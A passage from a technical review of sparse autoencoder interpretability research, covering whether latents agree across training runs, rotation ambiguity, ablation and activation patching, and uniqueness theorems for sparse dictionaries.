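Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. However, this subspace is far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so two such subspaces would overlap considerably by chance. Equally large sets of stable latents had an effective dimension of about 620. The researchers do not claim that every unstable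 latent results from a rotation.

### Rotation in factor analysis

Statisticians face the same ambiguity in factor analysis, which describes many measured variables with a few underlying factors. In matrix form, the description is

X ≈ ZYᵀ

where each row of X is an observation, Z contains each observation's factor scores, and Y shows how the factors contribute to the variables. If R is a rotation, then

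(ZR)(YR)ᵀ = ZRRᵀYᵀ = ZYᵀ

so the rotated factors fit the data exactly as well. The fit determines the subspace that the factors span, but not the axes within it.

Researchers choose the axes with a separate rule. One common rule, varimax, selects the rotation that makes the squared entries in each column vary as much as possible, so that a few are large and most are near zero. For example, if two observations have the scores (1,0) and (0,1), the squared scores in each column are 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes every squared score 0.5 and reduces the variance to zero, so varimax selects the original axes. This choice is a convention, because both sets of axes describe the data equally well.

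The convention can nevertheless recover real structure. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that varimax finds the original axes, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and take extreme values more often than a Gaussian variable does. If the factors are Gaussian with equal variances, every rotation gives the same result on average, so the axes varimax selects reflect chance patterns in the sample. They also developed a test for preferred directions, which detected them in CLIP's activations for photographs but not for random noise.

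Like varimax, the sparsity requirement in an SAE favours axes that give a few large coefficients. We therefore expect runs to agree on features that are rare and independent of one another, and to disagree where the activations have no preferred axes.

### Latents with close neighbours

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents in crowded regions are more stable across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite. The reasoning above also suggests that isolated latents should be the most stable, because every run would have to find them, whereas a crowded region would leave more freedom to rotate.

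They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on a layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of k. They called a latent stable if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and unstable if it had no match in either. When they tested what predicts stability, they left out latents with a match in only one of the other runs. A latent's crowding is the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

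At k = 64, crowding distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency. Combining six statistics from a single run, including these two, raised the AUC to 0.869. Crowding was also the best single predictor in GPT-2, although its AUC there was only 0.698.

Crowding and stability both depend on decoder cosines, so Lim and colleagues checked whether geometry alone could explain the result. They randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no latent reached a cosine of 0.7 with its best match. They still labelled the closest matches stable, in the same proportion as before, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501).

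They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that attract many latents in every run, while isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights. Dorrell's result on mutually exclusive categories, such as letters and digits in base64, may explain why crowded latents would not rotate freely, because each of these latents has its own inputs, which can fix its direction even if its neighbours are close.

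Stability also fell sharply as k rose.

| k | Latents that fired at least 100 times | Stable latents, as a share of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At k = 256, most latents never fired in the evaluation, but this explains only part of the fall in stability. Among those that fired often enough to count, about 16 per cent were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the fixed threshold of 0.7 with one based on the cosines between random latents at each k. This raised the share of matches at k = 256 to between 12.6 and 15 per cent, still far below the 66 to 84 per cent for smaller values of k. The activation vectors have only 512 entries, so an SAE with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and its objective does less to favour particular axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found a milder trend in GPT-2, where the unstable share rose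 from 5 to 12 per cent as k increased from 32 to 80.

All runs in both studies received the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes latents easier to match, so agreement may be lower when the order changes too.

### Matching by direction and matching by activation

Most of these comparisons use decoder directions, which show what a latent adds but not when it fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that similarity in direction and similarity in firing can be completely independent, even if both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly. Two latents can have the same direction but never fire on the same input, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions.

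Absorption is an intermediate case. If the latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" in only one of two runs, comparing decoder directions would still show a perfect match.

Lim and colleagues checked whether their matched latents fired on the same text. The median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90 at k = 64 and k = 128. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so these latents had not simply matched any nearby direction. At k = 64, the correlation was higher in the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87).

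A high correlation can still leave a substantial difference in what two latents contribute. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measures the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, as

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of coefficients over many inputs, and r is the length of the second list divided by that of the first. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. With c = 0.8, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, it is 0.56, more than half the size of the original contribution. In the absorption case, if the second latent is inactive on 30 per cent of the S words and otherwise identical to the first, then c = 1, r and ρ are both √0.7, and the error is 0.3.

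Li also removed a latent from an image model and, separately, removed its match from another run. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by a relative squared error of at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12, 41 or 70 per cent of pairs passed. In the first setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7. When Li kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder rows within an SAE, none of the 640 pairs passed, even though their decoder cosines were exactly 1.

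Matches can also be one-sided. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* applies its measure of shared activation energy (the average squared coefficient) to a small model trained on children's stories. Two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The first latent shared 98.8 per cent of its energy with the second, but this shared energy made up only 54.8 per cent of the second latent's total. The second therefore had the same label as the first but also corresponded to other latents.

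Part of the disagreement in activations comes from the encoder. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,072 known features. For a ReLU SAE, the average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.98, but the correlation between learned and true coefficients was 0.83. When they kept the learned directions and solved for the best sparse coefficients on each input, the correlation rose to 0.98. This did not help when the learned directions were wrong.

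### Methods that make runs agree

Choi and colleagues then removed the encoder from training altogether and solved for the coefficients before every update of the dictionary. On activations from image and language models, agreement between runs was 17.6 per cent higher for directions and 35.9 per cent higher for coefficients than the average of six kinds of SAE.

Another option is to change the penalty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, only 0.3 per cent of the latents in an ordinary ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents were unstable, but this SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the SAE with k = 64. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared weights. Among latents that remained in use, the share with a strict match rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.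 However, about 90 per cent of the latents dropped out of use, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by selecting a smaller dictionary. They did not test this by training an ordinary SAE of that smaller size.

Their results without the penalty are also much lower than those of Lim and colleagues for the same layer of the same model, with fewer than 10 per cent of latents having a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a latent in another run. The dictionary was twice as large, but the difference in results is great enough that other training details probably matter too.

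Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

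Agreement between runs can come from a shared starting point rather than from structure in the model. Archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder direction from representative data points, had seemed much more stable than ordinary ones. But in *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that all of the archetypal runs had started with the same decoder directions, so they agreed perfectly before training. With random starts, the average distance between a direction and its closest match (one minus their cosine) fell during training from about 0.88 to 0.35 in archetypal SAEs and to 0.17 in ordinary ones. Ordinary SAEs also agreed more closely than archetypal SAEs when both used the same shared starting directions.

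Starting every run from the same point is a convention, like using varimax on Gaussian data. It can let researchers reuse labels across runs, but the resulting agreement is not evidence about the model. Brzozowski and Chung argue that agreement is evidence for a latent only if the runs start far apart and converge during training.

Training runs from different starts can converge on the same wrong latents. Absorption lowers the training loss, so training favors it in every run and may produce the same gap in the S latent each time. In the artificial data of Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true features across methods and settings, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. But those features occurred independently of one another, so the data contained none of the parent and child pairs that cause absorption.

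## Whether interventions fix the meaning of a unit

Agreement between training runs doesn't establish what a latent means, so researchers also test units by changing them inside the model, running the later layers as usual, and measuring how the output changes. This rules out some explanations that correlations don't. However, some interventions depend on the rest of the basis, and others depend on further choices by the researcher.

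### Adding a vector and zeroing a coefficient

Take the unit (1,0) and the activation vector (3,2) from the earlier example. Adding (1,0) gives (4,2) whatever the other basis vector is. Ablation, which sets the unit's coefficient to zero, subtracts the coefficient times the unit's vector. The coefficient is 3 if the other basis vector is (0,1) and 1 if it is (1,1), so the results are

(3,2) − 3 · (1,0) = (0,2)

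(3,2) − 1 · (1,0) = (2,2)

Both ablations move the activation vector along the same line, but by different amounts. Replacing the coefficient with its average or its value on another input has the same problem, because the size of the change still depends on the coefficient.

Attribution scores estimate how much each unit contributes to an output. A common score multiplies a unit's coefficient by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that coefficient. Suppose the later layers compute 2x₁ + x₂, which equals 8 at (3,2).

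| Other basis vector | Gradient for (1,0) | Coefficient of (1,0) | Score of (1,0) | Score of the other unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The scores add up to 8 in both bases, but a different unit has the larger score in each. Because this output is linear, each score also equals the drop in output from ablating that unit.

Computing the gradient for (1,0) or the effect of adding (1,0) requires only the unit's own vector. But neither shows that (1,0) is a unit of the model. In the basis (0,1), (1,1), adding (1,0) lowers the first coefficient by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the same experiment changes two units.

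In an SAE, absorption makes the difference between ablation and addition especially large. Ablating the latent for words that start with S has no effect when the input is "short", but a researcher can still add its decoder direction.

### Projection and the choice of inner product

A researcher can also remove a direction by subtracting the activation vector's projection onto it. The projection of (3,2) onto (1,0) is (3,0), so subtracting it leaves (0,2), whatever the other basis vectors are. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) discuss a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues used the same difference-of-means vector for refusal in two ways. They added the vector to activations, where its length matters, and removed its direction by projection, where only the direction matters.

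Projection requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. Another is

⟨u,v⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂

Under this rule, (1,0) has length one and is perpendicular to (1,1). Its inner product with (3,2) is 3 − 2 = 1, so removing the projection leaves (2,2), the same result as ablating (1,0) in the basis (1,0), (1,1). Projection therefore requires choosing which vectors count as perpendicular to the unit, though not choosing the other basis vectors.

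Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product suits a language model. In its final step, the model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next word as a vector γ, and the word's score is λ · γ. If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, all the scores stay the same but the angles between word vectors generally change, so the training loss does not determine those angles.

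They therefore chose an inner product based on how concepts relate. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A concept's direction among the word vectors is the average difference between pairs such as "queen" and "king". The chosen inner product, called a causal inner product, makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

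To estimate one, Park and colleagues assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to

⟨u,v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The assumption leaves one number per dimension undetermined, and they set these numbers to 1 without a principle that requires it.

The steering vector for a concept is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the concept's direction among the word vectors. Its dot product with that direction is positive, and its dot products with the directions of separable concepts are zero, so apart from its length it is a dual vector. The formula resembles the Fisher discriminant, but here the difference of word vectors is used to read the concept, and the inverse covariance matrix converts that difference into a steering vector.

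In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of 27 concepts had a consistent direction, and most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. Adding the male-to-female vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king". When the prompt was "Long live the", adding enough of the vector removed "king" from the five most likely next words.

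The near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this particular inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. Yao and colleagues explain that random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the inverse covariance can produce the same pattern. The steering results are separate evidence, but they cover only the final layer. Adding a vector there changes each word's score by a single dot product, so the experiment does not test how later layers would respond to a vector added earlier in the model.

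Inside an attention head, even the ordinary angles between vectors can be arbitrary. The head compares a query vector with key vectors using dot products. If we double the first entry of every key and halve the first entry of every query, the dot products stay the same and the network computes the same function. But the keys (1,1) and (1,−1), which were perpendicular, now have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Yao and colleagues point out that a method that discards stored keys based on their cosine similarity could therefore discard different keys in two equivalent networks. The position encodings in many current models restrict such changes but do not rule them out.

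One objection is that researchers study a particular trained network, whose weights and angles are definite. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that a property is specific to one set of weights if it differs between equivalent networks. A broader claim would need evidence that the property is stable across training runs.

### Whether the effects of units add up

Ablating units one at a time doesn't show what happens when several change together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the separate effects of SAE latents predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of their contributions, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. They then measured one output, such as the model's preference for the correct verb over an incorrect one,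 and fitted the formula

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + … + θ₁₆s₁₆

where sᵢ is 1 if latent i's contribution remains and 0 if it does not. Their measure, SAR₁, is the share of the output's variance across subsets that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained. A value of 0.05 means that separate effects explain 95 per cent of the variance. They estimated it by fitting the formula to 256 subsets and testing it on another 128.

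If everything after the intervention were linear, SAR₁ would be zero in any coordinates. With a non-linear function, it depends on how we divide the activation vector. Suppose the activation vector is (3,3,3), and the later layers apply a ReLU to each entry and add the results. If we divide the vector into (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3), each contribution we keep adds 3 to the output, so SAR₁ is zero. If we instead divide it into (−1,2,2), (2,−1,2) and (2,2,−1), which are also perpendicular to one another and have length 3, the output is 0, 4, 6 or 9 when we keep none, one, two or three of them, and SAR₁ is 0.03.

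Ma and colleagues made the same comparison in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, using six behaviours in each. They rotated the 16 contributions at random, preserving their total and the space they span. The SAE's own coordinates had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the SAE and 0.1196 for the rotations. The gap was smallest for comparing numbers in Mistral, where the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656 and the SAE did better on only 54 per cent of prompts.

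This is evidence in favour of learned bases, because only the coordinates differed in each comparison, while the space, the total contribution and the later layers stayed the same. The learned coordinates gave a simpler account of the model's behaviour. This may be because the later layers process the latents' contributions fairly separately, as in the ReLU example, or because a few latents make most of the difference. If one contribution is much larger than the rest, its presence or absence determines most of the output, and a formula with one number per latent can capture even a very non-linear response. A rotation would spread that contribution over several coordinates. In either case, the comparison shows that the SAE's coordinates are better than random ones, but another trained dictionary might do equally well.

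SAR₁ also depends on the size of the intervention. Removing only half of each contribution lowered it in eight of the nine cases tested, as we would expect if the model is closer to linear over short distances.

Even the effect of adding a fixed vector can depend on which other vectors a researcher adds. Ma and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions with 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions. Adding up the directions' separate effects left 64 per cent of the variance in accuracy unexplained on new combinations. Including a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39 per cent.

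### When a patch succeeds through an unused pathway

Activation patching copies part of the activation from one run of a model into another. To patch along a direction v of length one, a researcher changes x to

x + (v · x′ − v · x)v

where x′ is the activation vector from the other run. If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because the same vector both reads the value and writes it.

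Their example is a network that converts a number t into the hidden values h = (t,0,t) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals t. The value h₃ carries the number to the output. The value h₁ also equals t but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from a run with t = 5 into a run with t = 1 along (1,1,0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to change h₂, and it leaves h₃ unchanged.

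Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. They searched the neurons of the MLP in layer 8 and, separately, the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100 per cent mean the preference reversed on average.

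| What the researchers patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the relevant later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part that the MLP's second matrix maps to zero is removed, and patching the whole MLP has almost no effect. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

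Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation can include such directions too. In the small network, the obviously correct direction is (0,0,1). They show that removing its ignored part leaves (0,0.4,0.2), and that patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

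Although Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining vector to length one in their tests, that calculation does not. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it restores the full output of 5. It also restores the full output for the illusory direction, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the small network.

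The distinction also depends on the axes there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation can exchange the roles of the two directions. One such rotation uses the perpendicular axes (1,1,0)/√2, (1,−1,2)/√6 and (−1,1,1)/√3. The second has no effect on the output and the third is always zero, so the supposedly illusory direction now carries the number to the output. They argue that an equivalent change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

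Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence, because the patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the model's preference, because several components may share a signal, and three effects of this size could together change the answer. They also argue that if the MLP normally supplied the information, patching the whole MLP should have worked too, and it did not. They recognise that the MLP could contain two signals that cancel, but find it implausible that this would happen in so many MLP layers.

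### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals to compare interpretability claims with the evidence for them. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
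| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would the change have caused refusal on this prompt? | It would have done so on this prompt | It would do so on other prompts |

A unit can detect a property of the input without controlling the model's related behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found an SAE latent that fired on 88 per cent of invented names and no real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not make the model refuse more often.

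An intervention that changes the output shows that the change is sufficient, but not that the unit is necessary, since another pathway might produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that to establish necessity on a particular input, researchers must specify what else stays fixed. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation vector is greater than 1, and the vector is (3,2). If the basis is (1,0) and (0,1), ablating (1,0) gives (0,2), and the model no longer refuses. If the basis is (1,0) and (1,1), ablating (1,0) gives (2,2), and the model still refuses. Whether the unit is necessary for refusal therefore depends on the basis, even though the model and the input are the same.

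Steering has a similar limit. If adding a vector makes a model more honest, the vector can be used to control honesty, but it may combine several concepts or act through a pathway that is normally inactive. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector also works on other kinds of text, has a specific effect, and combines predictably with other interventions before concluding that it represents a variable in the model's computation.

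In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, researchers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends partly on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use in a weaker sense.

Some researchers argue that a method only needs to succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere.

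Joshi and colleagues trace the problem in SAEs to the training objective, which different sparse dictionaries can satisfy about equally well, as when the two runs found different axes for the same plane. Researchers can't use interventions to choose between the dictionaries, because ablating or amplifying the latents of either one gives correct measurements. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a single latent's label is stable only if every equally good solution contains that latent, though its position in the list and its scale may differ.

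## When the units of a dictionary are unique

A description is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from unimportant choices such as the order and scale of its units. Good reconstruction does not guarantee this, since two training runs can produce different axes for the same plane and reconstruct it equally well. Mathematicians have proved uniqueness by making a further assumption about the coefficients, either that they are independent or that they are sparse.

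### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers source signals from mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones in one room. It assumes that each mixture is a weighted sum of the sources, that the sources are statistically independent, and that at most one source is Gaussian. If there are at least as many mixtures as sources, and no source's weights are a linear combination of the other sources' weights, these assumptions determine the sources up to order, sign and scale.

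Independence is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In the earlier rotation example, c and d are independent and each equals 1 or −1. The rotated coordinates u and v are also uncorrelated, so correlations cannot show which pair is the original. But u and v are not independent, because exactly one of them is zero on every input.

Many ICA methods look for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. One measure of closeness to Gaussian is the average fourth power of a variable with mean zero and variance one, which is 3 for a Gaussian. It is 1 for c and d and 2 for u and v, so the original axes are further from Gaussian. For Gaussian sources it is 3 in every direction, so it can't identify the original axes, for the same reason that varimax can't.

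Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that independence is not enough to identify the sources if the mixing can be non-linear. They showed how to construct, from any set of independent continuous sources, a second set with the same distribution in which every variable depends on every source. The construction stretches each source until it is Gaussian, rotates the Gaussian variables and reverses the stretching. No one can tell from the mixed data alone which set is the original. They also trained more than 12,000 models designed to separate such sources, and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

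An SAE's decoder is linear, which excludes this construction. But its dictionary usually has more latents than dimensions, which basic ICA does not allow.

### Sparse combinations

Sparsity can replace independence as the condition that makes a dictionary unique. Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of at most two dictionary directions. If a₁ only occurs with a₂, the vectors that include a₁ lie in one plane, and other axes could describe that plane equally well. If a₁ also occurs with a₃, some vectors lie in a second plane. The two planes meet only along a₁, so the data determine the line along which a₁ points.

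Hillar and Sommer (2015), among others, turned this reasoning into a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that at most K directions are active at once, and that each set of K directions produces enough different vectors to fill a K-dimensional subspace. A second dictionary that represents the same vectors, also using at most K directions at a time, has a finite number of such subspaces. A finite number of smaller subspaces cannot cover a whole one, so one of the second dictionary's subspaces must be the same as the original. When two original subspaces share only one direction, the matching subspaces in the second dictionary meet along the same line. The second dictionary must therefore contain every original direction.

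The theorem compares dictionaries of the same size with the same limit on active vectors. It also requires that no two sparse sets of coefficients produce the same activation vector. A researcher who trains an SAE on a language model does not know the right size or limit.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend the result to competing dictionaries of other sizes. They postulate that a model's representation f(x) of any text x has the form

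f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are M directions of length one, which they call atomic. The coefficients z(x) are non-negative, and at most K of them are active on any text. The directions must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This guarantees that f(x) determines the coefficients. If two sets of K coefficients produced the same vector, their difference v would have at most 2K non-zero entries and Av would be zero, so v would have to be zero too.

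The theorem also needs a richness condition. For every set of K atoms, the combinations of coefficients that occur must not fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. When K is 2, every pair of atoms must occur together in infinitely many proportions. No finite collection of texts can meet this condition, so it applies to all possible texts rather than to a training set.

Now suppose that another dictionary with m directions and at most k active vectors also describes every f(x) exactly, and that its directions satisfy the same kind of inequality. It must be the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its units, if any of these conditions holds:

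- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

The atomic dictionary meets only the first condition, so no dictionary can meet the other two. Every exact description therefore needs at least K active vectors on some inputs, and a dictionary smaller than the atomic one needs at least 2K.

To prove the last part, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the vectors that build it in the competing dictionary. If fewer than 2K vectors are active at once, these links always allow a one-to-one pairing that includes every atom, so the competitor cannot be smaller. For almost every choice of atomic directions in d dimensions, they also prove the bound

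k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10 per cent fewer vectors would need more than 300 vectors active at once. The proofs were checked with Lean, a proof-checking language.

The richness condition rules out the earlier colour-and-shape example, in which nine combined latents replaced six separate ones and halved the number of active latents. One latent could exactly represent "blue square" because blue and square always had the same strengths. If their strengths varied separately, a single direction could not represent all the combinations.

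But the condition also rules out features that never occur together, such as two colours of one object, and features that occur only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The theorem therefore does not apply to the hierarchies in which researchers have observed splitting and absorption.

It also does not rule out dictionaries that are at least as large as the atomic one and have more active vectors. For example, we could replace a₁ with a vector along a₁ − 0.5a₂. The atom a₁ is then a multiple of the new vector plus 0.5a₂, so every input can still be reconstructed exactly, but some inputs need one more active vector. A researcher who does not know K could not distinguish this dictionary from the atomic one by exact reconstruction.

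### Dictionaries smaller than the atomic one

An actual SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has atoms, if atoms exist, and it only approximates the activation vectors in its training data. Peng and colleagues argue that it should still learn many of the atoms, a claim they call the recovery principle. They compare the dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", so the vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk".

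The table shows how many words three different vocabularies need for each scene.

| Vocabulary | Tree by a sidewalk | Tree alone | Sidewalk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tree", "sidewalk" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "sidewalktree", "nosidewalk" | 1 | 2 | Not possible |
| "sidewalktree", "tree" | 1 | 1 | Not possible |

Only the ordinary words cover all three scenes. But if nearly every scene contained both a tree and a sidewalk, the invented words would give shorter descriptions on average. The argument therefore works only if the exceptions are common enough to matter and the limit applies to the longest description rather than the average one.

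The corresponding theorem assumes that the SAE has the right limit, k = K, and that its reconstruction error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. In the data, every atom must be absent reasonably often when any other atom is present, and the strengths of active atoms must vary widely. The dictionary then contains a close approximation of atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

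The guarantee covers only a small part of a large dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows as the square root of m. Trained SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations with known atoms.

Another version of the theorem covers families of one parent atom and two child atoms, where a child is active only when its parent is. It guarantees that a sufficiently large dictionary has latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child, but not that their directions are right. With p for the parent and c for the child,

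zₚaₚ + z꜀a꜀ = (zₚ + λz꜀)aₚ + z꜀(a꜀ − λaₚ)

for any λ. If λ is positive, the same units are active on both sides, so the data do not determine the child's direction. If λ is −1 and both atoms have strength 1, the parent's coefficient becomes zero, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues exclude negative values by letting the child be much stronger than the parent on some inputs, where the parent's new coefficient would have to be negative.

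### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different data will share latents, and that large SAEs will contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that convert a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, keeping the 32 largest coefficients in the smaller SAEs and up to 128 in the larger ones.

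In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the decoder directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent of those for Nemotron matched a direction in each of the five larger SAEs with a cosine of at least 0.7. Matching latents by the correlation of their activations instead lowered these shares to 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. Latents that fired often were more likely to persist in the larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

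They repeated part of the test for Gemini with a different seed and with a higher k in the smaller SAE.

| Latents | Match in a run with another seed | Match in every larger SAE | Match in every larger SAE, with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At least 32 per cent of the latents in the smallest SAE reappeared with another seed but did not persist in all the larger SAEs. A latent can therefore be highly reproducible at one size without being an atom. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, almost half of the latents had no match even in another run of the same size, so much of the disagreement there comes from training rather than from the size of the dictionary. Raising k reduced persistence in Nemotron's SAE with 4,096 latents from 69.4 to 63.6 per cent.

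To test whether latents depend on the training data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched from one collection to another. For the baseline, principal components, at most 15 per cent matched, and usually almost none did. This baseline is weak, because principal components can rotate freely among directions with similar variance. Some of the matches between SAEs are also less surprising because one of the five collections contained the texts of the other four.

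Agreement between the two models was lower. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini SAE, or 8 per cent, had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more with those of a latent in the largest Nemotron SAE. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 increased the count to 27,000, or 21 per cent.

To test the prediction about hierarchies, they used words grouped by first letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological rank. They looked for the single latent that best identified each category. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average result was best in one of the two largest SAEs.

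Some parent latents disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. The table shows how often Gemini's best latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
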